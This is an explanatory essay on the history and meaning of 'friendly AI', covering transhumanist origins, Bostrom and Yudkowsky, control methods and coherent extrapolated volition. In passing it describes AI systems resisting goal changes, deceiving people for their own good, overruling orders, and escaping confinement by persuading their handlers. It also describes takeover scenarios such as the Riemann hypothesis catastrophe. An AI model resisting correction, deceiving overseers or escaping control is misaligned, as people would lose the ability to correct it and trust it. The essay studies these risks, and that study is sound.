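# Friendly AI and the criticism of transhumanist motives for controlling superintelligence

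## Transhumanism, superintelligence and the origin of the term "friendly AI"

Friendly artificial intelligence (friendly AI) is a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human, whose own goals lead it to act well towards people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher working outside the universities, coined the term around 2000. Researchers used it until about 2015, when they switched to "AI alignment". Yudkowsky and many others who first took up the idea were transhumanists, who hoped that technology would take people beyond their biological limits. They thought a superintelligent machine could make this happen very quickly, or could destroy everyone. Critics have since asked how much that hope shaped the plan to set the machine's goals in advance.

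### Transhumanism and its organisations

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing, death and fixed intelligence. The biologist Julian Huxley proposed the word in 1957 for the belief that humanity as a whole, not just exceptional individuals, could transcend itself. Some of the technology that transhumanists have in mind already exists, such as drugs that improve memory or concentration. Uploading, which would mean scanning a brain finely enough to run the person's mind as software, does not exist. Cryonics exists only in part, since companies will freeze a body today but nobody knows how to revive one.

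A posthuman is a being descended from humans, or made by them, whose capacities far exceed those of any human alive now. This wide definition includes an uploaded person who had kept improving, as well as some machines that were never human. Transhumanists tend to trace their view to the Enlightenment, while some critics trace it to early twentieth-century eugenics, whose coercive programmes transhumanists condemn.

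The modern transhumanist movement began with the magazine *Extropy*, which Max More, who had moved to California from Britain, and Tom Morrow first published in 1988. In 1992 they founded the Extropy Institute. ("Extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder.) More wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense, and his own version had a libertarian slant that he later toned down. The Extropians held conferences, but their mailing list was probably more important. Many people first came across transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s, and many who took part in its debates never joined the movement.

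In 1998 the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. They wanted it to welcome transhumanists of all political views and to develop a form of transhumanism that academics could respect, without the cult-like atmosphere that some critics had noticed in earlier gatherings. By the mid-2000s the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries.

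The association's members had both hopes and worries about technology. A later version of its founding Declaration lists reducing existential risks among the urgent priorities for research and funding. Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for an event that would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He placed superintelligence high on his list of possible causes.

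### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general domains. Even a chess program that beats every human player does not qualify, because it excels in only one narrow domain.

The best-known account of how a superintelligence might arise comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an "ultraintelligent" machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than its makers could. The better machine could do the same again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence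 far behind. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

A Gizmodo writer pointed out that people who quote Good's passage tend to stop before the proviso, and usually omit the opening sentence about survival too. The proviso is odd because it relies on the machine to tell people how to control it. In 1959, Good had written that the intelligence explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Giving a machine the right aim and keeping it under human control are different safeguards, and friendly AI is closer to the first.

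Later writers called the intelligence explosion the technological singularity, or the Singularity. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction author, predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon after. Some transhumanists thought it more likely that no such sudden change would ever come.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) write in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that two things could make the change sudden. One is the self-improvement that Good described, and the other is what they call computing overhang. If computers keep getting cheaper for decades while the software for general intelligence proves very hard to write, there will be plenty of cheap hardware to run it on once somebody writes it. Copies of the program could soon outnumber humans, each perhaps thousands or millions of times faster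 than a human mind.

How such machines would act depends on their goals, and two claims have framed most of the discussion of this. The first is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) stated it as the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a brilliant machine could have no purpose beyond counting the grains of sand on one island. The thesis concerns what is possible, and Bostrom noted that giving a machine a chosen goal might still be hard in practice.

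The second claim, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. They would try to stay in existence, keep their goals unchanged, become more capable and acquire resources, because these are useful for nearly any purpose. Bostrom credited the underlying idea to Stephen Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 about the "basic drives" of advanced AI systems.

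The stock example is a machine whose only goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the prime numbers. More computing power would improve its chances, so the machine has a reason to turn all the matter within its reach into computers, including the matter people live on and their bodies. It also has a reason to stop anyone who might interfere. It could do all this without any ill will toward people. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, lists the example under Bostrom's name as the "Riemann hypothesis catastrophe".

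### The coining of "friendly AI"

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its purpose at the time was to speed up the development of AI, and Yudkowsky was working on a long paper, "Coding a Transhuman AI". In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, a message to the Extropians' mailing list on 18 April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) reminded readers that he had broken off from the long paper the previous September to write a small subpaper called "Friendly AI". The subpaper had since grown to more than twice the length of everything else. The name therefore goes back at least to September 2000, and the first people to read and comment on the theory were largely transhumanists.

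The term spread quickly. Two weeks later, the website of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil carried a short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (KurzweilAI, 2001), which contrasted the idea with the murderous machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator*. The finished version of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) came out on 15 June. It applied the term to AI systems that act in the real world to benefit people and not to harm them, however far beyond human intelligence they may go. The Riemann machine already appears in it as an objection that a sceptic might raise. This machine converts the whole solar system into computing material and exterminates humanity in the process.

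The document runs to nearly 280 pages and opens with endorsements from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and from K. Eric Drexler. Drexler had written *Engines of Creation*, the first book-length account of how machines might build things molecule by molecule, and chaired the Foresight Institute, which he had co-founded to prepare the world for that technology.

### The institutes and the people

Yudkowsky had meanwhile begun to worry about the machines whose development his institute existed to speed up. In 2005 the institute started work in Silicon Valley and concentrated on the risks of AI. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

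The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford University the same year, with Bostrom as its director. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* begins before the institute existed, with the growth of transhumanism, its mailing lists and Bostrom's early ideas.

From 2006 the Singularity Institute ran a public conference, the Singularity Summit, at first with Stanford University and with funding from the investor Peter Thiel. The *San Francisco Chronicle* described the first one as a coming-out party for transhumanism. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, as the main early funders of work on AI risk, and describes 2000 to 2012 as a period of close ties between AI safety and transhumanism.

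Individual careers show this. Bostrom is the clearest example, since he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association before he directed the Oxford institute. Yudkowsky first presented friendly AI to the Extropians. Anders Sandberg, also a regular among the Extropians, contributed to the World Transhumanist Association's founding FAQ while studying neuroscience in Sweden. He later wrote with Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong about "oracle" AI, a machine that only answers questions.

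The economist Robin Hanson was one of the more thoughtful participants in the same circle in the 1990s. He later had a long debate with Yudkowsky, which the Singularity Institute, under its later name, published as a book. Two of Hanson's chapters are titled "Friendly Teams" and "Friendliness Factors". His disagreement with Yudkowsky shows that people could take part in transhumanist discussions without accepting Yudkowsky's conclusions.

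### From friendliness to alignment

At the end of 2012 the Singularity Institute sold its name and its Summit to the organisation behind Singularity University, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It kept its goal for the time being. That October its staff met Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell, to discuss strategy. According to Open Philanthropy's record, *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own, and concluded that MIRI should "just go do it".

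By then the term had reached academic publishing. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig had described the idea in the 2009 edition of their standard AI textbook, and Springer's collection *Singularity Hypotheses* had included a chapter titled *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. Muehlhauser and Bostrom's article appeared in *Think*, a journal of the Royal Institute of Philosophy, in the spring of 2014. Muehlhauser was then executive director of MIRI, so the heads of both institutes had publicly argued for friendly AI under that name. They described their own organisations as the two working most directly on the problem.

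According to a wiki entry on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum LessWrong, "AI alignment" replaced "friendly AI" around 2015. The editors do not explain the change, but the entry suggests some likely reasons. They had to warn readers that "Friendly" with a capital F was a term of art, and that a Friendly AI need not be personable or even sentient. In 2009 they argued over whether its opposite should be "unfriendly" or "unFriendly", and one of them eventually asked Yudkowsky in person. The entry also ties the term to Yudkowsky's proposals and restricts it to superintelligence, so it did not suit a growing field in which many people worked on weaker systems and had their own ideas.

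"Alignment" is a broader term than "friendly AI". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of work on existential safety in AI, defines a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. A modest program can therefore be aligned, and so can a powerful one that serves a single company and is not friendly to anyone else. The newer term also had no association with the Singularity. Timelines Wiki dates the separation of AI safety from transhumanism to 2013–2022, which fits the change of vocabulary but does not prove that anyone chose "alignment" to avoid that association.

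In January 2024, MIRI announced that it had shifted towards policy and public communication during the previous year because its leaders had concluded that further AI development would by default lead to human extinction. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made this case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI still does some technical research, but it now calls for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until researchers understand such systems far better and can secure them against misuse. In 2001, by contrast, Yudkowsky had reviewed the policies open to governments and the public and put minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment, the proposal to give up developing the technology. He gave a plus sign only to selective support.

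## What "friendly" means, and how a friendly AI differs from a controlled one

The people who used the term "friendly AI" agreed about the clear cases. They would all have called a machine unfriendly if it killed everyone to prove a theorem. But they did not agree on what makes a machine friendly. Friendliness can be defined by outcomes (what the machine does to people and the world), motives (the goals it acts on), or design (how its makers built it). A machine can be friendly by one of these criteria and unfriendly by another, and most of the published definitions mix them.

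### Definitions by outcome, motive and design

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to mean external behaviour that a human would roughly call friendly, whatever mechanism produced it. The mechanism did not have to be a copy of the instincts behind human friendship. He would have been happy to use a machine that always took the first option in alphabetical order, if it produced friendly results and kept producing them while it rewrote its own code. He did not expect this to happen, because such a machine's actions would cancel each other out. As far as anyone knows, a mind can act coherently only by modelling the world and predicting the results of its actions, so most of the document is about goals and design, even though it defines friendliness by outcomes.

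Its glossary gives "Friendly AI" three senses: the field of study, an AI designed to be friendly, and an AI that is currently friendly. An AI whose friendly design had failed would still be a Friendly AI in the second sense, but not the third.

Yudkowsky remarked that twenty futurists would give twenty different accounts of friendly behaviour. Some picture a machine that runs a city's traffic, others one that runs a solar system. Some disagree only about facts. For example, he imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight in the legislature over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents, so a friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and have cars drive on that side.

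Yudkowsky's own quick summary of friendliness included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". The most important word is "involuntary". On this view, death may be bad only because people do not want it, and a friendly machine would probably not interfere with someone who chose to die. Yudkowsky called his working assumption volition-based Friendliness. The machine should not cause involuntary harm, should try to do something about such harm when it sees it, and should try to fulfil the requests of sentient beings.

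He thought programmers were almost certain to get some of this wrong, but that an AI that wanted to learn friendliness could recover from their mistakes. He distinguished three problems: making an AI that decides a particular question correctly, making one that can learn friendliness, and making one that wants to learn it. He thought only the last was unique to friendly AI.

KurzweilAI's introduction explains this with a car factory. Suppose an AI's absolute goal is to paint cars green, and the managers decide to switch to red. The AI will resist, because if it came to want red cars, it would paint fewer green ones. An AI that held the goal provisionally, and understood that it came from people who can be wrong, would treat the new instruction as better information about what to do. Friendliness in this sense includes wanting to find out what friendliness requires. According to a summary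 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, friendliness is the only top-level goal in this scheme, and the AI wants other things, such as improving itself, because they serve that goal.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) thought the best way to make a superintelligence beneficial was to give it philanthropic values, with friendliness as its top goal. He left open what friendliness means and how the machine should divide its goodwill, but argued that at least all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share. If the benefits were large enough, even a tiny share of them would give someone a very long and very good life.

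Bostrom also thought that a friendly top goal would last. An agent judges its options by the goals it has at the time, so a friendly machine would not choose to give up its friendliness, because doing so would make friendly results less likely. Similarly, somebody who tries to turn himself into a person who wants to hurt you is not your friend. Bostrom admitted that this argument may not hold for people, who often have no clear top goal, and saw it as a good reason to build a superintelligence that does have one.

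The argument applies equally to a bad goal. Bostrom himself gives the example of a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips and would resist any attempt to change that goal. If the programmers defined friendliness slightly wrong, the machine would protect the mistake, as the AI in the car factory protects green paint. The two accounts are compatible only if the machine's aim of being friendly stays fixed while its beliefs about what that involves can change. Bostrom came close to saying this when he suggested that people could ask the superintelligence to help work out the real intention behind a request. Still, he worried mainly about the machine losing a good goal, while Yudkowsky worried mainly about it keeping a bad one permanently.

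In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that he now thought "AI" and "superintelligence" were misleading names, and that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. The phrase describes something that steers the world very effectively towards certain results, without suggesting a humanlike mind. He now used "Friendliness" for what people want the machine to do and "Friendly AI theory" for how to make it do that. He compared this to the difference between explaining toast and explaining a toaster. His own account of Friendliness was coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better.

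This again defines friendliness by outcome, but Yudkowsky gave two examples of why an AI's early good behaviour proves little. An AI built around a reward button, which users press when it pleases them, might later fill the solar system with ever-larger records of its total reward. An AI trained to make humans smile might fill it with tiny smiley faces. Although neither would ever have friendly goals, both might please everyone who dealt with them while they were weak, since that would be the easiest way to get button presses and smiles.

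Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, reached many computer scientists through Russell and Norvig's textbook. They summed up friendliness as "a desire not to harm humans" that designers should build in from the start (quoted in Wikipedia's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*). *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) reproduces the rest of the passage among more than thirty definitions of the control problem and related terms. In that passage, Russell and Norvig say designers should recognise that their designs may have flaws and that the machine will learn and change, so they need a system of checks and balances, and goals that stay friendly as the machine develops. The textbook defines friendliness as a motive and treats the hard part as a design problem. Its definition is also narrower than the 2001 one, since a machine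 could satisfy a desire not to harm humans by doing nothing.

The 2008 chapter also distinguishes technical from philosophical failures, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. A failure is technical if the machine does not work as its makers expected, and philosophical if they tried to build the wrong thing, so that even success would not benefit humanity. The distinction is useful because a definition based on design alone can identify only technical failures.

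Muehlhauser and Bostrom wrote in 2014 about putting human, "or at least humane", values into an AI's utility function. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the AI acts to make that number as high as it can. This definition combines a motive with a particular kind of design. It would exclude the alphabetical machine, whatever its results, because that machine does not rank outcomes. "Humane" values are also meant to be better than a copy of what people now want. Yudkowsky had used "human" for what people are and "humane" for what, being human, they wish they were. For example, people can be cruel and wish they were not, and a machine with humane values would act on that wish.

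### Manners, harmlessness, laws and obedience

None of these definitions mentions a pleasant manner. In the dispute over the spelling "unFriendly", one editor of LessWrong's wiki entry *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* argued that confusing the technical term with the everyday word was the kind of mistake that could cause human extinction. Charm might even be a warning sign, because a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would far exceed people in social skills and could be pleasant to talk to while pursuing a goal that had nothing to do with them.

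The wiki entry requires good outcomes, so harmlessness is not enough either. A pocket calculator is harmless, and so is a superintelligence that switches itself off as soon as it starts. The editors call a safe oracle neither Friendly nor Unfriendly, because it may do good or harm depending on how its operators use its answers. They suggest "proto-Friendly" for an AI that is still dangerous but will eventually become friendly by changing itself.

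Many people's first idea of a safe machine comes from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. His laws forbade robots to harm a human or let one come to harm. Robots also had to obey orders that did not conflict with this, and to protect themselves when the other laws allowed it. Yudkowsky questioned an absolute rule that no AI may ever kill a human, though he understood its appeal, since any exception looks like a loophole. He asked whether a doctor is unfriendly for giving a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient who has requested it and given informed consent. People disagree about that case, but an absolute rule would forbid the injection regardless of what the patient wanted.

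People who defend absolute rules often have stories about wishes in mind. Yudkowsky called these Devil's Contract problems: the machine follows the letter of an order but violates its spirit. In the diabolic version, the machine resents its master and looks for an interpretation that will hurt him. In the golemic version, it misunderstands the order and, for example, polishes the dishes until they are as thin as paper. Yudkowsky thought people brought up such stories far too often, and that many of the stories wrongly gave the machine a human resentment of orders. A machine that wanted to do what people meant would have no reason to exploit a loophole in their instructions.

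KurzweilAI's introduction makes a similar complaint about fiction in which people impose rules on a machine that is hostile by nature. A machine has no nature until somebody builds it, so a designer who piles up safeguards against its supposed resistance is fighting something that doesn't exist. The introduction adds that if the machine ever stops wanting to be friendly, its makers have already lost.

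The difference between friendliness and obedience is harder to see, because a helpful machine will usually do as people ask. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Handing over box A would obey Fred without getting him the diamond. Yudkowsky wrote that a helper could instead tell Fred to ask for box B, let him look inside both boxes, quietly move the diamond to box A, or let him make the mistake so that he is more careful next time. All of these respond to what Fred wants, but they differ greatly in how much they let him decide, and calling the helper friendly does not settle which one it should choose.

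### Three test cases

In May 2010, the LessWrong entry defined a Friendly AI as one with a positive effect on humanity, which would include a machine that did good by accident. When editors argued about this, one who signed as Anonym described an AI that tosses a fair coin, destroys humanity if it lands heads or solves an outstanding mathematical conjecture if it lands tails, and then destroys itself. Under the entry's definition, the same machine would be friendly after tails and unfriendly after heads, which Anonym thought was silly.

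Vladimir Nesov had restored that definition. He held that nobody can get friendliness by luck, but that this should be argued for later, not built into the definition. In response to the coin example, he said that people should judge a system by what they expect of it, not by what happens afterwards. Anonym replied that this conceded the point. This seems right, because saying what you expect of a machine requires knowing something about its goals or design, so a purely retrospective definition fails. Yudkowsky's alphabetical machine does better than the coin-tosser because he required it to stay friendly as it modified itself, so it would be reliable even if nobody could explain why.

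If friendliness is defined by motive, a kind machine that disobeys is still friendly, and Yudkowsky thought a friendly machine would sometimes have to disobey. Suppose Fred has a genie and makes a dangerous wish. The genie tries to explain the danger, Fred angrily tells it to stop answering back and follow orders, and the genie grants the wish. Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between "murder by genie bottle and murder by bullet". In 2001 he had been more inclined towards obedience, and the glossary of that year describes an AI that does what you ask if nobody else gets hurt, or if the request concerns only your own body or property. The two views can be reconciled if Fred did not really choose the result, because he did not understand it. Whether a machine should obey then depends on how well the person understands the request, and neither text gives a rule for how much ignorance would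 justify overruling them.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky says that a helpful human should not guess at a friend's deeper wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are too bad at predicting each other and too ready to interfere with others "for their own good". He thought that genies need different precautions.

A friendly AI that ignores a person's orders may look just like a hostile one to that person. Yampolskiy quotes a forum comment arguing that nobody can use honesty as a sign of friendliness if a friendly AI would deceive people for their own benefit. Yudkowsky's plan includes a partial safeguard for a young friendly AI that finds that what people want is too confused or unpredictable to work out. It should leave the question open rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in an orderly way. This helps only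 when the machine recognizes that it is unsure, so it doesn't prevent confident mistakes.

The last case is a machine that obeys a bad master. A machine that efficiently kills a dictator's opponents on his orders may be perfectly aligned with him, but it is not friendly under any of these definitions. The 2001 glossary limits obedience to requests that hurt nobody else, and the textbook summary requires a desire not to harm humans. Bostrom thought it quite possible to build a superintelligence with the top goal of serving one particular person and no wish to rebel. Among the risks to guard against, he listed building a machine that served only its makers or whoever paid them. Engineers would find no fault in such a machine, because it would be doing exactly what its designers intended.

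### Capability, motivation and confinement

People can control a machine that isn't friendly, as the dictator does. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) describes control as the power to influence another system so that the world ends up in a state the controller wants. This control does not guarantee safety, because people often make unsafe choices. Yampolskiy included safety in his statement of the control problem, which is how humanity can "remain safely in control" while benefiting from a superior intelligence.

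Bostrom divided control methods into two groups. Capability control limits what a superintelligence can do, for example by keeping it on a computer without an internet connection. Motivation selection shapes its goals, for example by making friendliness its top priority. In Yampolskiy's summary, capability control also includes off switches and tripwires, which are tests that detect signs of dangerous behaviour. He reports general agreement that these methods are temporary at best. He also thinks designers probably must work on the machine's motives while building it, because it will be too late once the machine is in use.

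Friendly AI is a form of motivation selection. *Creating Friendly AI* rules out any solution that depends on the machine having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a solution would eventually fail. It also tells designers to assume that nobody can restrain the machine by force. Yudkowsky called this assumption conservative in the engineering sense, as when an engineer designs a bridge for heavier traffic than anyone expects. An AI that would stay friendly with nothing to restrain it should also be safe if it has less power.

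Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* also distinguishes machines by the way they work. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad and perhaps very long-term goals in the world. An oracle's users decide what to do with its answers, although they may be unable to check them. A genie's users still choose its tasks, but they face Fred's problem with every command. A sovereign with good goals would need no supervision, but people might be unable to stop one whose goals are bad.

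Yudkowsky had already described something like a sovereign in 2001. His "Sysop" would be a superintelligence that served as the operating system for all the matter in human space. It would make killing, harming or altering another person without permission as impossible as breaking a law of physics, but otherwise leave people free to do as they liked. Some people objected that no truly friendly AI would take so much power, even for a while. He answered that they were confusing absolute physical power with a human dictator's use of power over people. Humans evolved a tendency to abuse power, and a machine need not have it. This answers the claim that great power always corrupts, but anyone who relied on this argument would have to be very sure of the machine's goals.

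The boundary between limiting a machine and shaping it is not always clear. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, make a similar division between external constraints on a machine and safety that comes from its internal design. They class confinement as an external constraint but oracles as internal design. This makes sense if an oracle is a machine built only to answer questions, since a machine that would act if it were not locked up is merely confined. They considered both approaches promising in the medium term, but for the long term they preferred machines that learn human values and machines with a humanlike architecture.

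Muehlhauser and Bostrom discussed confinement, such as keeping a potentially dangerous machine off the internet, because it is the obvious alternative to friendly AI. They thought it insufficient for two main reasons. The first is that it pits human intelligence against superhuman intelligence, and people should not be confident of winning. The second is that it may only delay the danger. If one team has built and confined such a machine, other teams are probably close behind and may be less careful, and governments that see the value of having one first may put speed before safety. Bostrom had earlier warned that a superintelligence able to communicate only by text might persuade its handlers to release it. As preliminary evidence, he cited an informal experiment by Yudkowsky in which a person played the part of the machine. The experiment suggests that people can be persuaded, but it is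 weak evidence of how a real system would behave.

If a careful team builds a friendly AI, that does not by itself stop a careless team from building an unfriendly one. It helps only if the friendly AI can do something about the unfriendly one, and a confined AI probably could not. Muehlhauser and Bostrom expected a friendly AI to use its powers to do enormous good as well as to avert catastrophe. Their case against relying on confinement is therefore strongest if the friendly AI is free to act on a large scale, but that freedom leaves its makers much less room for error. Muehlhauser and Bostrom still thought confinement was worthwhile as an extra precaution during development.

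### Four ways for a car to stop

Yampolskiy distinguished four kinds of control by how much a machine decides for itself. He illustrated them with a passenger in a self-driving car who says, "Please stop the car!"

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway, because it takes the order almost literally.
- Under implicit control, the car uses some common sense and stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder of the road.
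- Under aligned control, the car works out that the passenger is probably looking for a toilet, and pulls over at the first rest stop.
- Under delegated control, the car does not wait for an order. It stops at the gym because it believes that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

Under implicit control, the passenger waits a few seconds longer than under explicit control but avoids being hit by a lorry, and hardly anyone would prefer the literal version. Aligned control is more useful if the car guesses correctly what he wants and more annoying if it doesn't, as when he feels ill and wants to get out but the car drives on to the rest stop. Under delegated control, the car treats his wishes only as evidence about what is good for him. *Impossibility Results in AI*, which gives more formal versions of the four kinds of control, describes the machine as deciding for itself what would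 be best for him in the long term.

Yampolskiy concluded that humanity can be "either protected or respected, but not both". If people stay in charge, they can give contradictory or malicious orders, and an obedient machine will carry them out. If the machine takes charge, people lose the power to decide. Implicit and aligned control lie in between and guarantee neither safety nor human authority. He thought the best available result was an equilibrium in which people accept a less capable machine to keep some control over it.

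The car example shows why authority and safety can conflict, but they do not always. Suppose the passenger shouts because he has seen a child run into the road. The car that obeys him literally is then the safest of the four, and the one that heads for a rest stop may kill someone. Obedience protects people when they know something the machine does not. Yampolskiy was chiefly concerned with superintelligence, which would usually know better than the people giving it orders. Obedience would then endanger people more often, so his trade-off is more plausible for superintelligence than for cars.

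Yampolskiy's account of delegated control is harder to follow. If people must choose between protection and respect, a machine that decides everything should at least protect them. But he also calls delegated control a safety nightmare and says that more autonomy means less safety, so people who delegate would get neither protection nor respect. Whether the machine protects them depends on its goals. The car that stops at the gym protects its passenger if it is right about what is good for him, and a friendly superintelligence would, by definition, act well towards people. Yampolskiy does not think people could rely on such a machine, because its values would differ from theirs. This is part of his wider argument that full control of advanced AI is impossible.

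He considered a fifth possibility that many transhumanists would like better, in which a human and an AI merge into a cyborg. He expected this to work only for a time, because the brain would become a bottleneck as the machine part improved, and would eventually play no part in decisions.

Researchers still use the scheme. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets aside explicit control, because literal obedience can be unsafe, and delegated control, because it amounts to losing control. It concentrates on implicit and aligned control, and renames the latter to avoid confusion with alignment in general. Because the paper counts delegated control as a loss of control, humanity would have lost control of a superintelligence like the one Yudkowsky hoped for, even if it made everyone's life better. The paper also describes a passive route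 to loss of control, taken from the International AI Safety Report, in which people may hand over important decisions one after another because they trust the systems or because their competitors are doing it.

### Giving orders and choosing goals

Yampolskiy complained that nearly all recent friendly AI research was about "how to put machines in control without causing harm to people". Muehlhauser and Bostrom would probably not have disputed this, since they wrote about the transition from human control to machine control as something to prepare for. They hoped that people, as the creators of their successors, could influence those successors' goals.

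"Control" can mean commanding a machine, which includes overruling it and switching it off, or it can mean having chosen the goals that the machine now pursues on its own. The passenger in the car that drives to the gym cannot command it. The engineer who gave the car the goal of keeping its passengers fit has greatly influenced where it goes, though he may be no more able than the passenger to turn it round.

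The friendly superintelligence that Bostrom described in 2003 would give its designers almost unlimited influence for a short time, while they chose its top goal. After that, it would keep the goal and might be too powerful for anyone to stop. Yudkowsky's provisional goals would spread the designers' influence over a longer period. The AI would keep listening to its programmers because they know something about friendliness that it has yet to learn, but it would treat what they said as evidence that other evidence could outweigh. He wrote that a truly perfect Friendly AI would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was.

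Objections to "control" can therefore be about different things. Some people think it is wrong to give an intelligent being orders, but a friendly superintelligence might take orders from nobody. Others think it is wrong for a few programmers to settle humanity's future by choosing the machine's goals. Giving the machine more freedom does not answer the second objection, because the machine would use that freedom to pursue the goals the programmers chose.

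## Whose values a friendly AI would follow

Muehlhauser and Bostrom thought it would be a mistake to give a superintelligence the values that most people hold now, even if programmers did so to avoid imposing their own opinions on humanity. They used the example of the ancient Greeks, who kept slaves. If the Greeks had handed control to machines and coded their own values as the machines' final goal, most people today would call the result a tragedy. A superintelligence protects its final goal, so later generations might never have been able to abolish slavery, even after they came to think it wrong.

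There is no reason to think people's current values are perfect. Yudkowsky had already suggested some ordinary practices that might horrify later generations as slavery horrifies people today. His examples included keeping chimpanzees in cages, sending children to school, and living without "sandestins", a word he left unexplained, presumably because people do not yet know what they lack.

If this is right, a friendly machine should promote the values its makers would have if they were wiser and better informed, rather than their current ones. Muehlhauser and Bostrom suggested giving the machine an algorithm for working out those values, and noted that philosophers had studied this approach to value for decades. But the Greek example does not show how to write the algorithm. Modern readers find it persuasive because they already know which of the Greeks' values were bad. A machine that starts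 from present values lacks this hindsight, so it needs a way to tell moral progress from other changes in values.

### How coherent extrapolated volition would work

Yudkowsky proposed that a friendly AI follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which he described as our wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we ..." and had grown up further together. The machine would work out what each person would regard as an improvement, so the standard for improvement would come from people themselves.

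It would begin with everyone alive at the time and model each person's mind in as much detail as needed. No ordinary program could do this, so the programmers would have to teach a generally intelligent AI how. The machine would then predict how a person's opinions would change if he gained new knowledge, thought for a year, or grew up for another fifty years. Yudkowsky wanted these to be questions of fact, which the machine could answer approximately without any moral opinions of its own.

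"Knew more" deals with factual mistakes, like Fred's belief that the diamond is in box A. "Thought faster" deals with poor reasoning. Someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see, after another week's thought, how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear.

"More the people we wished we were" deals with desires that people would rather not have. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real reason is that he hates Steve, although he sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, his plan would horrify him, so the machine would not count the murder as something he wants. The last condition, growing up together, accounts for the fact that people's opinions depend partly on whom they talk to. The machine would model these influences too.

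Each correction takes the modelled person further from the real one, a gap Yudkowsky called distance. At a short distance, the real person would readily agree with the conclusion once someone explained it. At a medium distance, the person would need a long education first, and at a long distance would find the conclusion incomprehensible. The machine would also measure how unpredictable a person's wishes are, which Yudkowsky called spread, and how much they contradict each other, which he called muddle.

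Next, the machine would look for agreement between people. It would consider how strong and clear their preferences were as well as how many people held them, so 10 per cent of humanity with a strong, clear preference might block 60 per cent with a weak and muddled one. It would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand. Yudkowsky thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but was probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

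To see how the steps fit together, imagine that Ana, Ben and Chloe live in a village with one well and some savings. Ana wants to spend the savings on a second well. Ben wants to change nothing, because he thinks the water is clean. Chloe, who buys her own water, also wants to change nothing, but only because she hates Ben and his children drink from the well. The water is making the children ill. If Ben knew this, he would want to do something about it. If Ana thought for longer, she would see that a cheap filter would be as good as a second well. Chloe is ashamed of her hatred, and without it she would want the children to be healthy. All three would therefore want the filter, though none has asked for it.

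They would still disagree about the rest of the money. However much they learned, Ana would spend it on a school and Ben on a chapel. Chloe's choice depends on whether she becomes religious, which nobody can predict. The machine would provide the filter and let the three of them decide how to spend the rest.
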